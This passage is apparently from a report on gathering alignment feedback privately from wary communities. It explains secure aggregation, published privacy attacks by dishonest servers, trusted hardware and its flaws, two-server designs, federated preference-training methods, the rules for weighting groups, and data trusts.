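| Yusuf | 1 | −7 −2 | −8 | 2 |

The server adds 2, 8 and 2 to get 12, then keeps only the last digit, 2, which is the true total. Each mask was added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancelled. The total reveals that one of the three people answered 0, but not which one. For each of the three possibilities, exactly ten sets of masks would have produced the same messages.

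*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a protocol for phones. The modulus has to be larger than the largest possible total, so 1,000 people answering 0 or 1 need a modulus of at least 1,001. Phones can't usually contact each other directly, so they exchange public keys through the server. Each phone in a pair then combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both phones the same secret, and expands that secret into one mask for each question. By the paper's formula for data transfer, a phone in a group of 1,024 would transfer about 230 kilobytes to answer a few questions, less than a typical photo.

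### When somebody drops out

If Yusuf's phone loses its connection before sending, the server has only 2 and 8, which add up to 0 modulo 10. The true total for Amina and Bilal is 1. The sum is wrong because it still contains the masks 7 and 2 that Yusuf's message would have cancelled.

To prepare for dropouts, each phone splits its secret into pieces beforehand and gives one to every other phone. A set number of pieces is enough to rebuild the secret, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. When Yusuf drops out, the remaining phones send the server their pieces of his secret. The server uses them to rebuild the 7 and the 2, then subtracts their sum, 9, from 0 modulo 10 and gets 1.

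But Yusuf's message may only have been late. If it now arrives, the server has both the message and his masks, so it can add 2 + 7 + 2 to get 11 and learn that his answer was 1. A dishonest developer could do this deliberately by falsely declaring that he had left. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues have each phone add a second, private mask and distribute pieces of that mask to the other phones too. The other phones release the pieces of Yusuf's shared masks if he has left, or the pieces of his private mask if he is still there, but never both.

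The number of pieces needed depends on how dishonest the developer might be. More than half are enough if its server follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it receives. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server can lie about who has dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some participants' phones. With a higher threshold, fewer people can drop out before the protocol fails. At two thirds, it fails once more than a third have dropped out.

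### What an exact total gives away

Bilal answered 0, so if the developer publishes the total of 2, he can work out that Amina and Yusuf both answered 1. A unanimous result reveals everyone's answer, however large the group.

Several totals together can reveal more than a single total. If 100 members produce a total of 26, and the same people without Yusuf produce 25, then Yusuf chose the first answer. The developer can also work out individual answers when no two groups differ by only one person. If it learns that Amina and Bilal total 1, Amina and Yusuf total 2, and Bilal and Yusuf total 1, it has three equations with three unknowns and can solve for each person's answer.

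Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, built an attack based on this principle. It targets systems in which people's devices jointly train a model, with a different group taking part in each round. The attacker is the server, and nobody can detect the attack because the server follows the protocol. The server records only the totals and who took part in each round, and from these it can infer whether a particular person's data included a particular record.

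A formal privacy guarantee therefore requires adding random noise to the total. One person can change a count by at most 1, so noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 gives differential privacy at ε = 1. The published count is then within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, whether 100 or 100,000 people answered. With randomised response at the same ε, randomly flipping answers alone adds an error of about ±59 to a count of 1,000 people.

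If the developer adds this noise, people have to trust that it does. Each phone can add a small share of the noise instead. But with 1,000 phones, one share has a standard deviation of only about 0.045, which is far too small to hide whether somebody answered 0 or 1. Each person therefore depends on the other 999 phones to add their shares.

### When the developer cheats

The masks work as long as the other participants are real people. But the developer usually decides who takes part, and it can put Amina in a group with 999 of its own accounts that all send 0. The protocol then runs as designed, and the total is Amina's answer plus her tiny share of the noise.

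Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, tested this attack on joint model training, where people's messages are model changes computed from their data. Their server chose one target and filled the rest of the round with fake devices that returned zeros. It then sent out a model with "trap weights", altered settings that make the model changes carry rough copies of the target's data.

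In one experiment, 50 participants each held 20 images. When the target was the only real participant, the attacker could separate out 87% of the target's images. That fell to 40% with ten real participants, 13% with 30 and zero with 40. The recovered images were noisy, but the trap weights produced many copies of the same image, and averaging the copies made it clearer. The attack also recovered text from film reviews, though less reliably when the model already classified a review correctly.

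A company can realistically do this. Boenisch and colleagues report that, for a research project, Google's researchers once placed 189 artificial devices in the live system that trains the company's phone keyboard. They also note that a change to a company's code often needs approval from only two or three employees. Kerkouche and colleagues think active attacks are less likely in practice, because they can leave evidence and companies care about their reputation. That argument is weaker here because Amina cannot check whether the other 999 participants exist.

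Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, describe an attack that needs no fake participants. The server sends the target a working model and everyone else a damaged one. Many neural networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is zero or negative, and the server sets the damaged model's weights so that these units always output zero. Training then leaves the damaged model unchanged, whatever the data. Everyone except the target honestly reports a change of zero, so the sum is the target's change. The attack works with any number of participants, and even a perfect aggregation protocol would not prevent it.

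Because the non-targets could notice that their models had stopped learning, Pasquini and colleagues designed a second version that disables only two of the model's settings for them. For the target, it trains those two settings to react only to a particular image. In tests on three public image collections, the attacker could tell with about 99% accuracy whether the target's data contained that image when the target trained on up to 128 images at a time. In the worst case, accuracy was over 96%.

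The same trick would work on simple preference labels. A developer could send Amina the real question and everyone else a question with an obvious answer, then subtract the expected answers from the total to find hers. Pasquini and colleagues' remedy should work here too. Each phone would calculate its masks from the shared secret and the question it received, instead of the model. If two honest people receive different questions, their masks don't cancel and the server gets a meaningless number.

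This remedy doesn't stop fake participants. Boenisch and colleagues considered having every participant prove that they had calculated their message correctly, but fake devices can do that too, and the developer can still subtract their messages from the total. They conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server, or if each of them adds enough noise locally to be safe without anyone else's help. A community that distrusts the developer would therefore have to go back to randomised response, with its much larger errors.

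A close-knit community may also be able to use a trusted directory of participants' keys, which Pasquini and colleagues note rules out simple fake-participant attacks. A congregation, for example, could register its members' phones in person. Boenisch and colleagues object that a dishonest server could register its fakes before training starts, so someone other than the developer would have to keep the directory.

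### Hardware that proves which program it runs

Companies have mostly responded with trusted execution environments. These are protected parts of a processor that run declared code on data the machine's operator cannot read. People send their true answers to this hardware encrypted, and a program inside it sums them, adds the noise and releases only the result.

Someone sending an answer needs to know which program will receive it. The chip shows this through remote attestation, in which it uses a key that only it holds to sign a statement containing a fingerprint of the software it is running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's version, which works roughly as follows.

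1. Google publishes the source code, so that anyone can compile it and check that the fingerprint matches.
2. It records the fingerprints in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can quietly remove or change an entry. It also records an access policy, which lists the programs allowed to process the data.
3. The phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that runs in protected hardware. It checks the attestation and confirms that both the service's code and the policy are in the log.
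4. The phone encrypts the answer, attaches the policy and uploads both.
5. The key service gives the decryption key only to a listed program that is also running in protected hardware. It also keeps track of past runs, so that the developer cannot average the noise away by repeating the count.

The program adds the full amount of noise, so the guarantee holds even if everyone else in the group is fake. If the developer surrounds Amina with 999 fake accounts that send 0, it receives her answer plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. That gives her the same guarantee as randomised response at ε = 1. In a count of 1,000 real people, the error is ±3, compared with ±59 for randomised response.

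Google has put several such systems into use. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes one that finds new words people type on Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. The previous method added noise on each phone. Against a server that looked at individual messages, it guaranteed only ε = 10 per device per day, which lets an observer's odds on a guess about a user's data shift by a factor of up to about 22,000 every day. The new system guarantees ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week, which limits the shift to a factor of 3. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, whereas the old method needed weeks and often failed in languages with few users.

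*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) extended the method to free text. Google's Recorder app uploads encrypted transcripts from some of the users who have agreed to help improve it. A small language model inside the protected hardware sorts them into topics, and Google receives only noisy counts (ε = 1). The developer can also ask the model other questions, such as whether the user is frustrated.

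For alignment feedback, this would fill a gap that randomised response leaves, because a model in protected hardware could sort people's written reasons for preferring an answer. However, the model may misread a comment, and no human could check the original. Also, Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as covering each user, while the technical paper on the system, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), counts each upload separately. The two guarantees are equivalent only if each person contributes one upload.

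In both systems, the program inside the hardware handles people's unencrypted data. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) announced a design that avoids this by combining the hardware with secure aggregation. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server can add up the messages without decrypting them. Small committees of participants' phones hold the information needed to decrypt the noisy total. Google is using the system to measure how well the classifiers work in SafetyCore, an Android service that protects people from unwanted content.

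Participants send only one message, which removes a practical obstacle. According to Gascón and Raykova, Google had already deployed two generations of secure aggregation, but their use remained limited because phones had to stay online for several rounds. Committee members still have to do more, as in Willow, a similar protocol in which they communicate repeatedly while everyone else sends one message (*OPA*, 2024). Who chooses the committees also matters, because if a developer could fill one with its own devices, the encryption would protect nobody and only the hardware protections would remain.

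Google doesn't use the combined design everywhere. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now trains some keyboard models by uploading encrypted raw training data to protected hardware, instead of combining model changes through secure aggregation as it did before. Outsiders can now inspect the server's program. In a live test, an English model trained this way performed as well as the existing one while using a third of the privacy budget. But the raw data now leaves the phone, and its secrecy depends on the protected hardware.

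### What people still have to trust

Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip manufacturer and the company running the service do not collude. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy fails only if the hardware has a flaw and somebody on the operator's side exploits it. That is more reassuring for people who worry about outside hackers than for those who distrust the operator, which controls the machines and may be able to open them up.

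Researchers have recently found several such flaws. The Google systems described in 2025 run on AMD chips with a protection called SEV-SNP. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on this protection. The attacker redirects data inside the chip during start-up, so a table that protects memory is never set up properly. The software hosting the protected program can then read and change the program's memory, or forge an attestation. *SKYFALL* describes another attack on AMD processors, which recovers protected data from traces left in the cache, the processor's short-term memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported both attacks in November.

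An operator with physical access to the server can also use a small, cheap circuit board that De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) present in *DDRop*. The board takes minutes to install and makes the server's memory silently discard new data, so the processor uses old data as if it were current. The team used it to forge attestations on TDX, Intel's competing technology. Chip makers don't promise to prevent attacks of this type. After other researchers had read protected data from a server's memory connections, AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Eichner and colleagues also exclude physical attacks.

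A genuine attestation can also mislead if it comes from a different machine than the one receiving the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into a common way of connecting to protected hardware. An attacker can let a phone verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

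A program can leak information through side channels such as the length of its encrypted data, the time it takes or the order in which it reads memory. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent this. Because Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new leaks, they added a layer of encryption. Somebody who breaks into the hardware in their design should find only encrypted answers, whereas the same break-in could expose whole transcripts in the Recorder system.

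Someone has to read the code, because attestation shows only that the server is running the published program, not that the program is safe or that the access policy sets a reasonable ε. Meta's analytics system also lets outsiders audit its protected code and compare the fingerprint, according to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024). Most congregations have no member who could do that, so they would rely on a security researcher or an organisation they trust. The reviewer would also have to keep checking the log, because a developer can publish a new policy for the next round of questions.

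The app on the phone handles the true answer before encrypting it, and it also checks the attestation. A developer that writes the app could release an update that sends the answer elsewhere or skips the check. Boenisch and colleagues point out that such software is usually proprietary and hard for users to inspect, and they recommend publishing it. Randomised response has the same weakness unless people roll the die themselves.

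### Splitting the work between two servers

A community that doesn't want to rely on chips can rely on a second organisation. Each phone splits its answer into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two independently run servers. With the same three people and arithmetic modulo 10, Amina could split her 1 into 7 and 4, Bilal his 0 into 3 and 7, and Yusuf his 1 into 9 and 2. The first server adds 7, 3 and 9 to get 9, and the second adds 4, 7 and 2 to get 3. They then combine their results to get the total, 9 + 3 = 12, which is 2 modulo 10.

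Each server alone holds only random digits. Phones don't have to exchange masks or wait for one another, and if one drops out, the servers leave out its shares. Fake participants are also less of a problem than with pairwise masks, provided that each server adds the full amount of noise to its own sum. If the developer runs one server, it may know what noise that server added, but the other server's noise still protects Amina. Adding noise twice raises the error in the count only from about ±3 to ±4.

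| Design, at ε = 1 | Error from noise in a count of 1,000 | What the developer gets if everyone but Amina is fake | What would expose true answers, apart from a dishonest app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | ±59 | Her randomised answer, which it receives anyway | Nothing on the server, which never has them |
| Pairwise masks, with noise shared among phones | ±3 | Almost certainly her true answer | Fake participants, or different questions for different people |
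| Protected hardware that adds the noise | ±3 | Her answer with the full noise | A flaw in the chip, or tampering with the machine |
| Two servers that each add the full noise | ±4 | Her answer with the second server's full noise | The two operators combining their shares |

The two-server design fails completely if the operators collude. Someone could also steal both sets of shares, or a court could order both operators to hand them over, so the operators should delete the shares once they have the totals and preferably work in different countries. A second server that the developer pays for and maintains offers little protection. Neither server can tell from its share whether an answer is valid, so a participant could add 500 to the count instead of 1 unless the phone also sends a proof that the hidden answer is valid.

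A community can choose who runs the second server, whereas it has no say in how AMD or Intel designs a chip. The operator could be a university, a civil-liberties group or a trustee acting for the community. It would need the money and technical staff to keep the server secure, and it would have to be willing to refuse if the developer asked for the shares.

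## Training on the community's own devices

A count is enough when many people judge the same pair of answers. But developers usually want labels on thousands of different pairs, and one model that learns from all of them. In federated fine-tuning, each client (a participant's device or a server that a community runs) trains a copy of the model on its local labels and sends back only its changes to the model.

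### One round of training

Suppose 1,000 members of the invented congregation belong to three branches of 600, 300 and 100 people, and each branch keeps its members' labels on its own server. In these branches, 80%, 70% and 50% of members respectively prefer the second answer given to the doubting Muslim, or 74% overall. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the reward model be a single number, the second answer's lead over the first.

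1. The developer's server sends every branch the current model, with a lead of 0. By Bradley and Terry's formula, this predicts that 50% prefer the second answer.
2. Each branch takes one training step, which moves the lead by the difference between the true share and the predicted one. The changes are +0.30, +0.20 and 0.
3. The branches send these changes and keep the labels.
4. The server averages the changes, weighting each branch by its number of labels. It gets 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.24, adds this to the model and starts the next round.

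A developer holding all 1,000 labels would have taken the same step, since 0.74 minus 0.50 is also 0.24. Further rounds bring the lead to 1.05, as before. This procedure is called federated averaging. It usually weights by the number of labels, as *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) does.

Sending a model back and forth is slow, so clients normally take many training steps before they report. Each copy then drifts towards its own community's opinion. If every branch trained until its copy fitted its members perfectly, the leads would be 1.39, 0.85 and 0, and their weighted average would be 1.09 instead of 1.05. The error is small here but grows as communities disagree more.

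The example also shows that keeping labels on the community's devices does not by itself keep them private. From a change of +0.30, the developer can infer that 80% of the largest branch chose the second answer. If the client is one person's phone with one label, the change is +0.50 or −0.50, which reveals that person's answer. Changes to real models are harder to read because they involve millions of numbers, but the attacks in the previous section recovered training data from such changes, so phones would still need secure aggregation or noise.

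### Small models that predict a choice

Each client can use its preference labels to run direct preference optimisation on the main model. But if clients start from different reference models, the same change stands for different rewards, and the changes can cancel when averaged. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, showed this with a tiny model, 120 public preference pairs and five simulated clients. After 50 rounds, training on pooled data had reduced the loss to about 0.42. Federated training without a common update of the reference stayed near 0.69, the loss expected from random guessing. When the server sent everyone a fresh shared reference every four rounds, the loss fell to about 0.62, still far above the pooled result.

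*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes FedBis, which trains the main model on the server rather than on people's devices. Each client trains a selector, a smaller model that reads a prompt and two answers and outputs "A" or "B". Every pair appears in the training data in both orders, so that the selector can't learn to favour whichever answer comes first. The client sends back either the retrained selector or only a small set of added parameters. The server averages the selectors and has the main model write pairs of answers to the server's own prompts. The averaged selector labels these pairs, and the server trains the main model on the labels.

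FedBiscuit, in the same paper, trains three or five selectors for people with different tastes. At intervals, each client tests all the selectors on some of its own labels and reports how badly each one did. The server then assigns the client to a selector that fits it well. The selectors label the new pairs by majority vote, which makes it harder for the main model to score well with answers that exploit one selector's mistakes.

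The error reports also leave the device. If one selector has learned to favour helping people tell their families that they have left the faith, a phone's report of a good fit with that selector reveals information about its owner. The method also forces the groups to be equal in size. With three selectors, doubters who make up a tenth of the clients would share a group with more than twice as many believers. Even if that group's selector favoured the responses the doubters prefer, the other two could outvote it.

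Wu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a public dataset that records which labeller gave each label. They split the data by labeller into 53 clients. The clients therefore correspond to real people, but those people had already handed over their labels and did not train any models themselves. Another AI model compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Summaries from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, won 67% of these comparisons before training, 49% after federated direct preference optimisation, and 87% with the best FedBis selector. The figures for LLaMA-2-7B were 77%, 77% and 92%.

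FedBiscuit did worse than FedBis in most of these tests. Wu and colleagues explain that the labellers had met regularly to agree on standards, which left little disagreement for separate selectors to capture. For question answering, they divided Reddit questions artificially among 200 clients and used upvotes as preferences. The best win rates against GPT-4 rose only from 2.4% to 4.6% for Gemma and from 4.8% to 5.6% for LLaMA. All of these tests measure how good the text is, so they don't show whether a model has taken on anyone's values.

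In *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the client does more of the work. It runs the whole feedback loop with its own reward and sends only model changes. In one experiment, the clients were ten users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and a program generated their feedback from their old ratings. Accuracy in predicting whether a user would rate a film highly rose from 63% to 78% in five rounds. But the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.06 for one user to 0.61 for another, so the average hid a user whose rankings the model barely predicted. Another experiment split 50,000 film reviews among five clients and used a sentiment classifier in place of human feedback. In a single run, the method roughly matched centralised training.

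### Sending scores instead of model changes

A client can also leave the main model entirely on the developer's server and only score its outputs. This takes two steps, which a team at the University of California, Irvine, developed in successive papers.

In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) train a model that uses a few of a group's past survey answers to predict what share of the group would choose each option on a new question. Groups train it together by federated averaging, which gives more weight to groups with more data. On the Pew Research Center's international surveys, with countries as clients, its predictions for countries left out of training were about 4% better than those of a centrally trained version. They also report 46% faster convergence, but that figure compares 634 federated rounds with 1,180 single passes in the central version. Each federated round included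 six passes of local training, so the federated version took more computing.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) then uses the finished predictor as each group's private judge. The server generates sample answers with its main model and sends them to all groups. Each group runs the predictor on its own examples, scores every sample between 0 and 1, and returns the scores. The server combines them into one reward per sample and trains the main model on these rewards.

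No individual's answer leaves the group, but a developer can still work out the group's views from the scores, so scoring does not protect people who fear the misuse of group results. For the US data, APPA scores a sample by how far its predicted shares are from the group's. On a question with two options, the score is 1 minus the difference between the predicted share and the group's share for either option. If a developer submitted the prediction "nobody chooses the first answer" to the congregation, it would get back 0.74 and would know that the group's predictor puts the share at 26%.

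### The averaging rule decides whose values count

Once several groups have scored the same answers, someone has to combine their scores into one number. Suppose the congregation has 800 members, and two other groups, one for Muslim students and one for Muslims with doubts, have 100 each. All three groups score four possible answers to the man who has lost his faith (the scores are invented).

APPA's rule also uses the past. For each group it keeps a running average of earlier scores, h, and gives the group the weight

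e^((1 − h)/0.1) / (the sum of the same expression over all groups)

A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's therefore gets 2.7 times the weight. If the averages so far are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, the weights are 12%, 33% and 55%. For each answer, the server multiplies each group's score by that group's weight, raises e to the power of each product, averages the results over the groups and takes the natural logarithm of that average.

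| Sample answer | Congregation | Students | Doubters | Mean weighted by members | Equal mean | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the imam | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.80** | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Confide in one relative | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.61 | **0.63** | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| List the options without advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.5** | 0.17 |
| Plan how to tell the family | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.4 | **0.24** |

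The groups' ratings are the same in every column, but each rule picks a different winner. Weighting by members picks the congregation's favourite. The equal mean picks an answer that the students love. The minimum picks an answer that no group likes much, because no group strongly dislikes it. The adaptive rule favours the doubters, because the model has served them worst so far, and it will shift weight away from them as their scores improve.

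These are political choices, even though they look like settings in a training script. Weighting by the number of labels, as PluralLLM does, reduces the influence of wary communities that answer few questions. Weighting groups equally gives each doubter eight times the influence of each member of the congregation. It also makes it important who draws up the list of groups, because a community that registers as two groups doubles its influence. Under the adaptive rule, a group can gain weight by reporting low scores, which encourages manipulation. A developer should therefore publish the rule and the list of groups before people answer, and ask the groups whether they accept both.

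### What changing the rule did in experiments

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (December 2025), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki compared the equal mean, the minimum, the maximum (the score of the best-served group) and an earlier version of the adaptive rule. They trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma on 2,554 questions from Pew's international surveys, with each country as one client. Real people had answered the surveys, but none of them took part in the training or knew of it.

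When the model had to predict how opinion was divided, the rule hardly mattered. On a distance scale where 0 is a perfect match, the mean, the minimum and the adaptive rule each scored 0.05 on average across countries and 0.06 for the worst-served country. The maximum did slightly better on average (0.03) and slightly worse for the worst-served country (0.07). One likely reason for the similarity is that the adaptive rule switches to the equal mean whenever a fairness index reaches 0.9, and the index was around 0.99 in these tests.

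The rules differed more when the task was to rank the options. On a score that rewards putting options in the right places, the adaptive rule had the highest average, 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the mean and 0.53 for the minimum. The minimum rule is designed to protect the worst-off, but the worst-served country scored 0.44 under it, compared with 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.47 under the mean. Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule, but acknowledge that the Pew questions may contain relatively little conflict between groups.

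APPA, published in April 2026, raised the switching point to 0.99 and used three small models. It tested them on the same international questions and on a US survey collection in which the clients are demographic groups such as Republicans or Protestants. The table gives scores for predicting the division of opinion between countries, where 1 is a perfect match. Each cell shows the average country's score, then the worst-served country's.

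| Model | Equal mean | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |

The paper's headline gain of 28% for the worst-served group comes from the ranking task, where Gemma's score for the worst-served country was 0.359 with the mean and 0.461 with APPA. The US results are less clear. When Gemma ranked options for US groups, the worst-served group scored 0.315 with APPA and 0.309 with the mean, both below its score of 0.318 before this training. For the smallest model, the minimum had a higher average score than APPA in predicting how US opinion was divided (0.823 to 0.780).

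Both papers measure success against the opinion predictor's estimates rather than directly against the survey answers, so an error in the predictor would go unnoticed. The model also gives one prediction for all countries. If that prediction can score 0.84 for the worst-served country, the countries' estimated opinions can't be very far apart, so the harder case of groups that want opposite things remains mostly untested. A country is also a poor stand-in for a community, since an Egyptian who has left Islam would be represented by the Egyptian average.

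### A separate reward model for each client

Researchers have also tried to avoid choosing a rule by giving each client its own reward model. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, found that plain federated averaging is a surprisingly good starting point. They simulated 40 clients in four groups that disagreed about whether answers should be elementary or PhD-level, and humorous or serious. When the groups were equal in size, the shared model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. After ten more training steps on each client's own labels, it was right 93% of the time. Training across all the clients had taught the model to detect humour and difficulty, but their opposite tastes had cancelled out, so each client's labels only had to establish which kind of answer it preferred.

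With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, the tastes no longer cancelled out. The shared model leaned towards the majority, and its accuracy was 62% after 200 rounds with the same ten local steps. Choosing clients evenly from the four groups raised this to 92%. Training for 400 rounds also brought plain averaging to 91%, so here imbalance mainly meant that the model took longer to learn the minority's tastes. Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD, finds such groups by testing which of several models fits each client best. On existing labels from 34 real annotators, FedGD reached 64% and plain averaging 63%, a difference much smaller than the variation between annotators.

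Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, add a 256-byte description of each client's tastes. They split a public dataset so that half the clients held only helpfulness labels and the other half only harmlessness labels. With 100 clients and Gemma-2B, the personalised model's answers beat an untrained model's 60% of the time on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness, compared with 43% and 76% for FedBiscuit.

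Those 256 bytes are the problem for a distrustful community, because they are meant to separate people by what they prefer. The server sorts clients by them, passes them to other clients in the next round, and later uses them to adapt the main model. A developer could use them to learn which people have similar preferences without seeing any labels.

Personal reward models may give a community's members answers that suit them, but they don't change the answers everyone else receives about the community's religion. A community that wants to influence the shared model still needs a rule for combining its views with other people's.

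| Method | What the client sends | Clients in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| FedBis | Changes to a selector | 53 labellers' existing labels; 200 artificial divisions of Reddit data |
| FedBiscuit | Changes to a selector, and how badly each selector fits | The same |
| FedRLHF | Changes to the main model | 10 film raters with simulated feedback; 5 divisions of film reviews |
| PluralLLM | Changes to an opinion predictor | Countries in survey data |
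| APPA | A score for each sample answer | Countries and US demographic groups in survey data |
| FedGD | Changes to a reward model, and which group's model fits best | 40 simulated clients; 34 annotators' existing labels |
| Koo and colleagues' method | Changes to a selector, and a 256-byte description of preferences | 10 to 100 divisions of a public dataset |

None of these experiments recruited a community and asked its members to train a model on their own devices.

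### A phone or a community server

The client in these designs can be one person's phone or a server that a mosque, union or association runs for its members. The smallest FedBis selector has half a billion parameters and needs about 1 gigabyte of memory at the usual precision, before any training starts. A 7-billion-parameter selector needs 14 gigabytes, more than the whole memory of most phones. Wu and colleagues ran their clients on a data-centre graphics card. PluralLLM also uses a 7-billion-parameter model to process the questions, which is reasonable for a group's server but unrealistic for a member's old phone.

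Data traffic is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Jiang and colleagues calculate in their *Vision Paper* that sending a full model with 70 billion parameters would take 280 gigabytes per round, so clients send only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they put an adapter at 670 megabytes in one passage and at about a 2,000th of the full model, or 14 megabytes, in another. The difference matters to someone with a limited data plan. An average client in the summary experiment would have taken part in 47 rounds and used 63 gigabytes to send and receive adapters at the higher figure, or 1.3 gigabytes at the lower one. Jiang and colleagues consider the higher figure manageable for organisations with good networks, but do not say the same of individuals.

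Phone-based training leaves out people with cheap, old or shared phones, and those who can't risk having the app on a phone that relatives check. FedBis also relies on labels from people's everyday questions to a model on their phone, so the half of US adults who never use a chatbot would have nothing to contribute. A community server can take answers given on a shared computer, on paper or in a conversation after prayers.

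A community that runs its own server also has more control over the software than phone users, who depend on the developer's app. It can have somebody inspect the training program, keep the approved version, record all outgoing data, and skip a round if a question looks like a trap. Several communities could also run the averaging server. They would then choose the weights themselves and give the developer only a finished selector, although the developer could still decline to use it. Jiang and colleagues list control of that server among the field's unsolved problems.

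Storing all the members' true answers on the community's server makes them easier to expose than if each person's labels stayed on their own phone. A thief, a court or a hostile relative on the committee needs to get into only one machine to see everyone's answers. Members also have to trust whoever has the server's password with their answers, though they no longer have to trust the developer with them.

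## Placing an independent trustee between community and developer

When a community keeps its members' answers on its own server, someone has to look after the answers. A data trust gives that job to an independent trustee with a legal duty to the members. The trustee collects the answers and decides what the developer may learn from them. Members can sue the trustee for putting anyone else's interests first.

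### Whom the trustee serves

In a trust, a trustee holds and manages something for other people. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposed using trusts for data. People would pool their rights under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a trustee would use those rights to bargain with companies for all of them. There would be many trusts with different terms, so people could choose one and later switch.

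Trustees owe the beneficiaries undivided loyalty, which is a stricter duty than the usual one to take reasonable care. They can accept payment for their work, but they cannot otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. If a beneficiary sues, the trustees have to prove that they acted properly. A court can also enforce the trust.

Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that a company with a business interest in the data cannot be its trustee, because it would have to serve its shareholders and the beneficiaries at the same time. They therefore reject legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to offer technology companies tax breaks and other incentives to accept limited duties of loyalty to their users. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. If they are right, an AI developer could not win over a distrustful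 community by appointing itself trustee.

The name "data trust" does not guarantee any of these duties. In ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people*, the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, acknowledges that people use the same term for different approaches. A community should therefore check whom an organisation has to serve and what members can do if it fails them. The details vary by country, but the main differences are these:

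| Organisation | Whom it must serve | What a member can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | The beneficiaries | Sue the trustee, or ask a court to intervene |
| Data cooperative | The cooperative, which its members own | Vote out the board; suing the directors personally is usually harder |
| Licensed intermediary | Its customers on both sides, under contracts and a regulator's rules | Complain to the regulator, or sue under the contract |
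| Contract research firm | The client, in this case the developer | Rely on the consent form and data protection law |

A research firm may protect members' names carefully, but its contract obliges it to deliver the findings. If the congregation's members objected to a result, the firm could not withhold it, because the developer could sue for it. A cooperative gives members more say than a trust, though a majority can outvote the doubters. The two can also be combined. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that a trust's terms could require the trustees to consult members continuously, as a cooperative would.

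### The first pilots and a legal dispute

The ODI uses the term "data trust" for a legal arrangement in which somebody independent looks after the data. It ran three pilots between December 2018 and March 2019 with money from the UK government. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one concerned images and sound recordings that could help reduce the illegal wildlife trade, and another food waste. In the third, public authorities in London looked at data on energy use, parking spaces and charging bays for electric cars.

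These pilots didn't ask a wary community for its opinions, and they lasted only a few months, which is too short to show whether a trustee stays loyal under pressure. Their lesson about decision-making still applies to feedback. *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, a report on the pilots by Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, describes trusts as most useful when many people provide data and disagree about its use. In that situation, the way the trust makes decisions is crucial to its legitimacy.

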